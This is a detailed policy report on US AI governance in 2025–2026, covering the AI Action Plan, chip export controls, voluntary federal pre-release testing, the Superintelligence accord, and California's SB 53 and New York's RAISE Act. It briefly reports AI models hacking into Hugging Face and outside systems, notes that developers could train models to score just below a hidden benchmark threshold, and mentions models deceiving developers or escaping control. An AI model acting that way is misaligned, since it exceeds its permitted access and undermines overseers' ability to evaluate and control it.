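The government's main body for testing AI models survived. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it six tasks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing:

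- act as the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research
- run unclassified tests of what AI models can do and of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems
- coordinate testing methods with other agencies
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies
- help write guidelines, and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards

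CAISI dropped the word "safety" from its name but kept much of the safety testing. Its main weakness is that its agreements with companies are voluntary. Under the Biden order, companies had to give Commerce the results of any safety tests they had run. CAISI can run its own tests, which provide better evidence than a company's own reports, but only on models that the company has published or chooses to share.

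### The reasons officials gave

In the January 23 order, Trump described the earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and wrote that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias". The White House explained the reversal most fully six months later, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says that Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy so early. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he argued that heavy regulation would unfairly help established companies and could paralyse the technology.

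The word "foreshadowed" is apt, because the reporting duty put little burden on companies and the real objection was to what might come after it. That worry was reasonable, since a government that collects safety test results will at some point read one it dislikes and want the power to act. Vance's point about established companies fits the duty badly, because only companies with very large training runs or clusters owed reports. A start-up would have been exempt until it reached that scale.

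None of these statements explains why the government was better off not knowing who was training the largest models. An administration concerned mainly with national security would normally want that information, even if it never intended to regulate anyone.

### A plan addressed to agencies

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They called its contents "policy recommendations". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the plan in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies, so publication alone gave AI developers no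 new duties.

The recommendations fall under three "pillars": accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Sorted by whom they affect, they look like this:

| | Rival states | Partner countries | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls with stricter enforcement | Sales in packages with approved security | Faster permits, federal land and more power for data centres |
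| Models | Tests for backdoors and censorship | Sales in the same packages | Free choice of whether to publish; testing by agreement |
| Pressure | New controls on parts for chipmaking machines | Tariffs and export rules against those that supply rivals | No federal contracts for models with "ideological bias" |

### Deregulation and federal money

The first recommendations are about removing rules. The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold back AI, and the budget office was to work with every agency to revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was to review investigations begun under Biden and drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review orders and settlements from finished cases and seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

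The federal government had few AI rules to repeal, so the measures against state laws mattered more. The White House recommended that agencies with discretionary funding for AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before making awards, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934.

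The plan names no state and does not define a burdensome rule. It also promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, so a governor cannot tell which laws would cost the state money. Legal limits probably explain some of this caution. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on grants to states must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Tying cuts to the "effectiveness" of a grant looks like an attempt to show that the condition is related to the grant's purpose.

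*Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the idea with a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had just abandoned. It did not settle whether an executive-branch version would meet as much resistance. Trump went further in December 2025 with an order directed at state AI laws.

### Building compute at home

The infrastructure pillar would exempt many data-centre projects from detailed environmental review, open federal land to them and keep older power plants running to supply them. An executive order signed the same day directs agencies to identify and financially support large projects. According to the House Science Committee, a data centre qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or has $500 million from its main sponsor.

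The Biden order had also singled out large clusters, but it required their owners to report them. A cluster of H100s at the reporting threshold would have drawn very roughly 70 to 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. An American company that built a data centre of about this size had to report it in 2024, but from July 2025 could ask the government for support.

Under the AI Action Plan, the Defense Department would seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power during a national emergency. The plan relies on contracts, although the government could try to compel such access under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

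### Denying chips and selling the "stack"

The plan supports chip controls on the grounds that advanced computing power makes new military capabilities possible, so denying it to foreign adversaries is a matter of national security. A senior official told CBS News that the aim was to keep the most advanced American technology out of other countries' hands.

The AI Action Plan's best-known chip proposal is *location verification*, a way for an exported chip to show roughly where it is. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The method could expose smuggling without inspectors visiting every building. It would not detect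 a Chinese company renting the chip over a network, and the plan has no proposal on remote access.

The plan's text in AGORA directs Commerce and two White House offices to "explore" the use of location features in advanced chips, in collaboration with industry. This is much weaker than the tracking requirements that Defense One (2025) described. *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches, But Key Details Like Chip Location Verification*, from the market research firm TrendForce, more accurately reported that the details were unsettled.

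The plan asks Commerce to write export controls for the subsystems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict sales of complete machines to China but leave many subsystems uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker may still be able to import important parts and build its own machines. The new controls would fail if suppliers in other countries sold what American companies may not, so the White House also wants allies to adopt American restrictions and not "backfill" in this way. It would respond to backfilling with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule. The plan also calls for intelligence agencies to help track diverted chips, and for more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no export control officer.

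The policy towards partners was almost the opposite of the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed allocations. The White House now wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies would propose complete packages, Commerce would choose among them, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. Buyers would have to meet American security requirements, which the plan left undefined. The White House argued that countries unable to buy American AI would buy from rivals and come to depend on them, a security argument that also suited the commercial interests of American chipmakers.

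The plan's support for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to reconcile with chip denial. The White House argues that such models have strategic value because they could become global standards, and it lets developers decide whether to publish them. The plan does not discuss the drawback that Chinese companies can download American open-weight models as easily as companies elsewhere can.

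### Safety research and testing without duties

Outside its deregulatory chapter, the plan also acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests current. Part of the reason it gives is that American models are ahead, so their dangers show what adversaries will have later.

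The plan's section on research acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, on *interpretability* (how a model works internally), *control* (keeping a system under human direction) and *robustness* (resistance to attempts to trick or sabotage it). Safety researchers have worked on all three for years. The White House justifies the spending mainly by military need, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, but the research could be equally useful for preventing accidents.

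None of this requires a developer to do anything. A company can decline to let CAISI test a model, and it can release a model even if the test goes badly. The plan does not specify what officials should do with an alarming result.

The AI Action Plan does propose compulsion elsewhere. To stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous pathogens, it would require every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms instead of "voluntary attestation". The White House was evidently prepared to accept mandatory customer checks as a defence against a catastrophe, at least for laboratories that depended on federal grants.

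Frontier developers also face one real condition, a political one. Under the plan, the government would buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Another order of July 23 put this into effect, and developers may comply partly by disclosing information such as a model's evaluations. The government could attach safety conditions to its purchases in the same way, without any new law on private development, for instance by requiring a CAISI test before an agency buys a model, but the plan proposes no such requirement.

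### How supporters and critics read it

Business groups mostly praised the plan for its infrastructure and deregulation measures. In statements that the White House collected and the American Presidency Project archived, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and liked its focus on removing roadblocks. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, endorsed the parts on permits and workforce training.

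More surprisingly, several organisations that work on AI risk were pleased too, so support for testing without regulation evidently extended well beyond the administration. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called the plan "a very promising start" but also discussed its gaps. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, thought each of the three interpretability measures seemed useful for the security of frontier AI, and welcomed the work on standards and evaluations. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the federal government should stay at the forefront of evaluating national security risks.

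CAISI cannot keep a product off the market, as the Food and Drug Administration can, so Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, went too far in its praise when it likened the plan's system of AI evaluations to that agency's approvals. LawAI set a more useful standard when it wrote that government needs the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against these risks. The plan offers the personnel and expertise but not the authorities.

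More than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which accused the White House of letting technology and oil companies write the rules. Anthropic welcomed the AI Action Plan's measures on infrastructure and safety research but wanted a legal duty for frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices. It also objected to the administration's decision that same month to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. That decision fits poorly with the plan's language about denying adversaries computing power, although the plan names no individual chip. CSET pointed out that the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks, although the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

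### What the government had carried out by late 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin. That would have meant by July 2026 at the latest. Progress has been uneven, and fastest where the government was spending money or dropping rules.

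The three orders on permits, exports and ideological bias came out with the plan. The science office asked for complaints about federal regulations in September 2025. In December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Action Plan as a reason. The National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for automated laboratories. It also committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to an Allen Institute for AI project to build open models for science.

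The plan's safety items are harder to trace. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's staff matched several of the plan's research recommendations to specific new programmes, but reported no launch of the DARPA programme on interpretability and control.

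Chip policy took the most confused course. BIS had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule and hoped to propose the new rule in August 2025, under a title about sharing AI technology with "trusted U.S. partners". Instead, it sent White House reviewers a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS's regulatory agenda had described a more "streamlined framework" for sending American AI abroad.

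The draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes licensing tiers based on planned computing capacity, with separate treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The draft would also have required investments from foreign companies. An official called it preliminary, but BIS had written it less than a year after scrapping Biden's worldwide licensing scheme, and had named it after a plan to sell American chips to every willing partner. The administration had not decided how much to limit sales to partners in order to keep track of the chips.

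MLex (2026) reported that in July 2026 BIS was still planning an export measure for AI technology that year. The remote-access rule of November 2026 finally repealed the Diffusion Rule and carried out some of the AI Action Plan's aims on diversion. It also dealt with rented chips, which the plan had left out.

The two most specific chip proposals had made less progress. Nvidia developed optional software to report a chip's location in late 2025, but there is no sign that BIS has made such a feature compulsory. BIS also does not appear to have issued the proposed controls on chipmaking subsystems. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of Commerce's trade agenda, mentions no rule on them and lists a related rule, on certain machines that deposit metal layers on chips, among projects not expected within a year. BIS did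 remove three facilities in China from a programme that let approved buyers receive some controlled goods without individual licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). That change took effect at the end of 2025, about two weeks before BIS relaxed its policy on selling H200s to China.

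## Voluntary federal testing and binding state laws in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new framework for examining AI models before their release, but only if their developers agree. The AI Safety Institute had already tested a few models on those terms in late 2024. The order did not restore the duty to report large training runs. The binding rules on frontier developers come from California, and New York's will take effect on January 1, 2027. The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws since December 2025.

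### The order of June 2

The administration acted because new models could be used to attack computer networks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model that could work out how to exploit software flaws, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. The company said it had found thousands of flaws. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses, provided they get the model before attackers do, and much of the order is based on that idea.

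Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony. Under the leaked draft, which Gizmodo obtained, developers could voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. The version Trump signed shortened the period to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, deals first with defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Another section directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

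The section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is still developing is covered
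- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure

The 30-day period is a maximum, so a company could offer officials two days and still meet the terms. It ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

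NSA staff can test a model themselves, but the benchmark measures only hacking, a narrower scope than that of the Biden reporting duty. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers might never be covered.

The order also gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. It does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, although it requires consultation with CAISI's parent agency. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

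The order's framework section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as a basis for a licensing system. A later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

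### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones.

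Lutnick used the same kind of company-specific letter that had restricted Nvidia's chips in 2022. Whether export law reaches this far is unsettled. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. BIS's long-standing opinion is that providing computing power over a network is not an export, which suggests that the reply is not one either, although it could contain controlled technical information.

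Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had by then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

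The order did not require either company to cooperate, and the framework was unfinished. But both companies had just seen a competitor lose two products for 18 days. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order has no penalty for staying out, though companies that do might find it harder to win government contracts. The possibility of another letter is probably a much stronger reason to take part.

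The letter is the clearest case so far of a control aimed abroad serving as domestic oversight. It could not directly forbid Anthropic from training a model, but a licence requirement that covers foreign employees could seriously disrupt a laboratory that depends on them. Officials can also impose such a requirement without publishing a standard or facing ordinary judicial review.

Five Democratic senators objected to this unpredictability in August. In a letter described in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), they asked what standards the administration applied, which agencies decided and under what law, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that unpredictability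 made the problem worse but that price mattered more.

### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark, and with it the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. An official told Axios that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

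Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House showed the final version to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September article, reported that the companies could not scan or photograph it and that the people involved were essentially working from memory. The companies reportedly still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered. One person said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

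Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and excludes open ones. Excluding open models fits the AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models but makes little sense as a safety measure. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot take back weights it has published, so testing before release matters most for open models.

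The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. That gap became harder to defend after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents of its own.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October the government refused to release the documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

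The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page framework, dated July 31, and 28 messages sent to AI laboratories between June 25 and September 17, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore choosing trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not show how many models the government has tested or what it found.

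There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. If it were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn what officials worry about. These reasons mostly don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as the steps for submitting a model or the rule for choosing partners. Publishing those would reveal little and would let outsiders judge whether officials treated companies alike. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called the secrecy "baffling".

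### The accord of September 29

The next federal step was public but even less specific. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. An outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, and a board committee receives the internal and external auditors' reports.

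Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. He planned to appoint a board of about ten people to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

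Even voluntary audits can be valuable, since an auditor sees things that a regulator reading a public report does not. But each company designs the controls that its auditor checks, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed could pass, while one with demanding controls that sometimes failed might not. A company that ignored its promises altogether could conceivably face a Federal Trade Commission case for deceiving the public, but the administration has told the agency to drop legal theories that burden AI companies.

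Events that week supported both sides of the argument about self-policing. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

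### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed the first binding American law on frontier AI safety exactly a year before the accord. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started a training run intended to exceed that number.

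The law's heavier duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that danger and protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

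When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. This requirement covers unreleased models, which the federal accord and framework do not clearly cover. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

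New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the fines and brought the law closer to California's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
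|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, counting later stages of training | The same |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
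| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law lets a state stop a training run or requires a developer to pass a test. SB 53 does not require an outside audit either, so the voluntary accord goes further than the binding law in that respect. California adds a penalty if a large developer breaks its own published framework, but the company still writes the framework and could respond by promising less.

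The fines are small for companies this large, and far below the penalties for illegal chip exports. In California, a developer that hides a serious incident risks a fine of $1 million per violation. Developers may worry more about losing customers because of the publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

The definition of an incident is a larger weakness. Under SB 53, an event generally counts only if it killed or injured someone, a catastrophic risk came true, or a model deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. A model could break into another company's network without meeting any of these conditions. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

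The compute threshold is another weakness because, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules. Such rules are a real concern for a company that would have to follow 50 different laws, but less so when there are two laws that New York deliberately made similar.

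The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and directed the president's advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

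A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an Act of Congress or a valid regulation based on one. The administration ended the federal reporting duty, and its framework is voluntary, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

The task force would therefore probably have to rely on the Constitution. It could argue that California is regulating a national market, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge might do better, because SB 53 makes companies publish their safety frameworks, whereas the old federal survey was confidential. California could answer that the law makes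 a company describe its own safety practices, not take a position on a contested political question.

The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. That law concerns decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so the case may not settle much about frontier safety. There is no sign of a similar federal suit against SB 53. A bipartisan draft bill released around the time of the June order would temporarily preempt some state AI laws.

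### What a developer must disclose today

Suppose that in December 2026 a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. It does not have to tell any federal or state agency that the run has begun, how large it is or where the chips are. Its duties look like this:

| Stage | What the company must disclose | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
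| Start of the run | Nothing about the run; its general safety framework must be public | The public | $1 million per violation in California |
| Internal use of the model | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Serious incident | A description, within 15 days or 24 hours | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
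| Before release | Nothing compulsory; access for up to 30 days by agreement | NSA and other federal agencies | None |
| Release | Report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | $1 million per violation in California |

From January 1, 2027, the company must also comply with New York's law if it develops, deploys or operates the model there. Federal officials may learn of an incident through California, because SB 53 lets the state pass reports on to them.

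A well-funded start-up with less than $500 million in revenue could begin the same run with much lighter duties. California would still require it to report serious incidents and publish basic information when it released the model, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. The start-up would not have to publish a safety framework or, while only its own staff were using the model, send the state a summary of the model's capabilities.

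## Chip bills and frontier AI bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing statutory limits on China's access to AI chips, but none of its bills on frontier model safety had got nearly as far. The chip bills are due to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy. They matter even though many of the limits already exist as BIS rules, because an administration can loosen a rule within weeks, as this one did for the H200.

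### The chip bills

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the first attempt to require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before exporting them to China, with his GAIN AI Act. The Senate put it in its version of the defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 that October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Negotiators for the two chambers dropped the provision in December. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which bars exports to China from delaying American orders.

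The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The November 2026 BIS rule made the bill partly redundant because it covers shipments of chips to data centres abroad. The bill covers access itself, so it could probably also apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December.

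Three other bills are further along: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include them in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Its unnamed sources expected congressional leaders to publish the full text within days and described the late changes to the three bills as minor. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it.

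| Bill | Lead sponsors | Votes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | Senate, 77–20, within the defence bill, October 2025 | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler | House, 369–22, January 2026 | Waiting in the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks; Representative Brian Mast | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, January 2026 | Cleared for the defence bill |
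| Chip Security Act | Senator Tom Cotton | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 2026 | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Senator Pete Ricketts | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Cleared for the defence bill |

#### AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that Senator Banks's office reposted. If the bill became law this month, the ban would last until at least June 2028, about seven months before President Trump's term ends.

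The ban would not cover the older H200. But before licensing exports of such chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that they would not reduce American supply, break the rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. It also could not give blanket approvals. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July statement by the senator's office, describes these provisions. Under the January rule, the exporter vouches for most of this. Requiring Commerce to vouch for it too, as the bill would, might have slowed the approval of nearly 900,000 chips in six months.

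Congress would also get 30 days to block a licence for these less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That power is probably weaker than it sounds, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision of this kind only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has had a similar power over foreign arms sales for decades and has never stopped one that way, although presidents have sometimes delayed or changed a sale to avoid an embarrassing vote.

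The negotiated text also has provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, against remote access to advanced chips abroad. Part of what the Remote Access Security Act aims to do could therefore become law even if that bill never gets a Senate vote.

#### Chip Security Act and MATCH Act

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require exporters of advanced AI chips to track the chips' location or monitor their inventory. Exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Under the AI Action Plan, agencies only have to "explore" location features.

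Industry groups objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. That objection became less convincing on November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. These customers are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia's software may be easier to defeat than a tracking feature built into the chip. A company that only has to monitor inventory could presumably meet the requirement with good records and inspections.

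Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce and State departments would negotiate with allies whose companies sell chipmaking machines, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to get them to adopt controls like the American ones. Faisal reports that the allies would have 150 days. If they refused, the United States would apply its own licensing requirements to their companies' equipment. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

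The allies won one concession in the negotiations. The original bill would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so refusing permission could eventually reduce the output of factories that China has already built.

### Does the president support them?

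Al-Eqtisadiah notes that Trump has repeatedly said China should not be able to buy Blackwell chips or the newer Vera Rubin generation, and Banks says the AI Overwatch Act would write the president's own policy into law. Trump does not seem to have endorsed the three bills, and in mid-July the administration had taken no public position on them. When Democrats pressed for votes in September, a White House spokesman told Roll Call that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history," but he did not back the legislation.

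A president can agree with a restriction but dislike being legally bound by it. Trump has treated chip sales as negotiable in talks with Beijing, most clearly with the H20 in 2025. A statutory ban on Blackwell sales would prevent him from offering the best chips in such deals until mid-2028.

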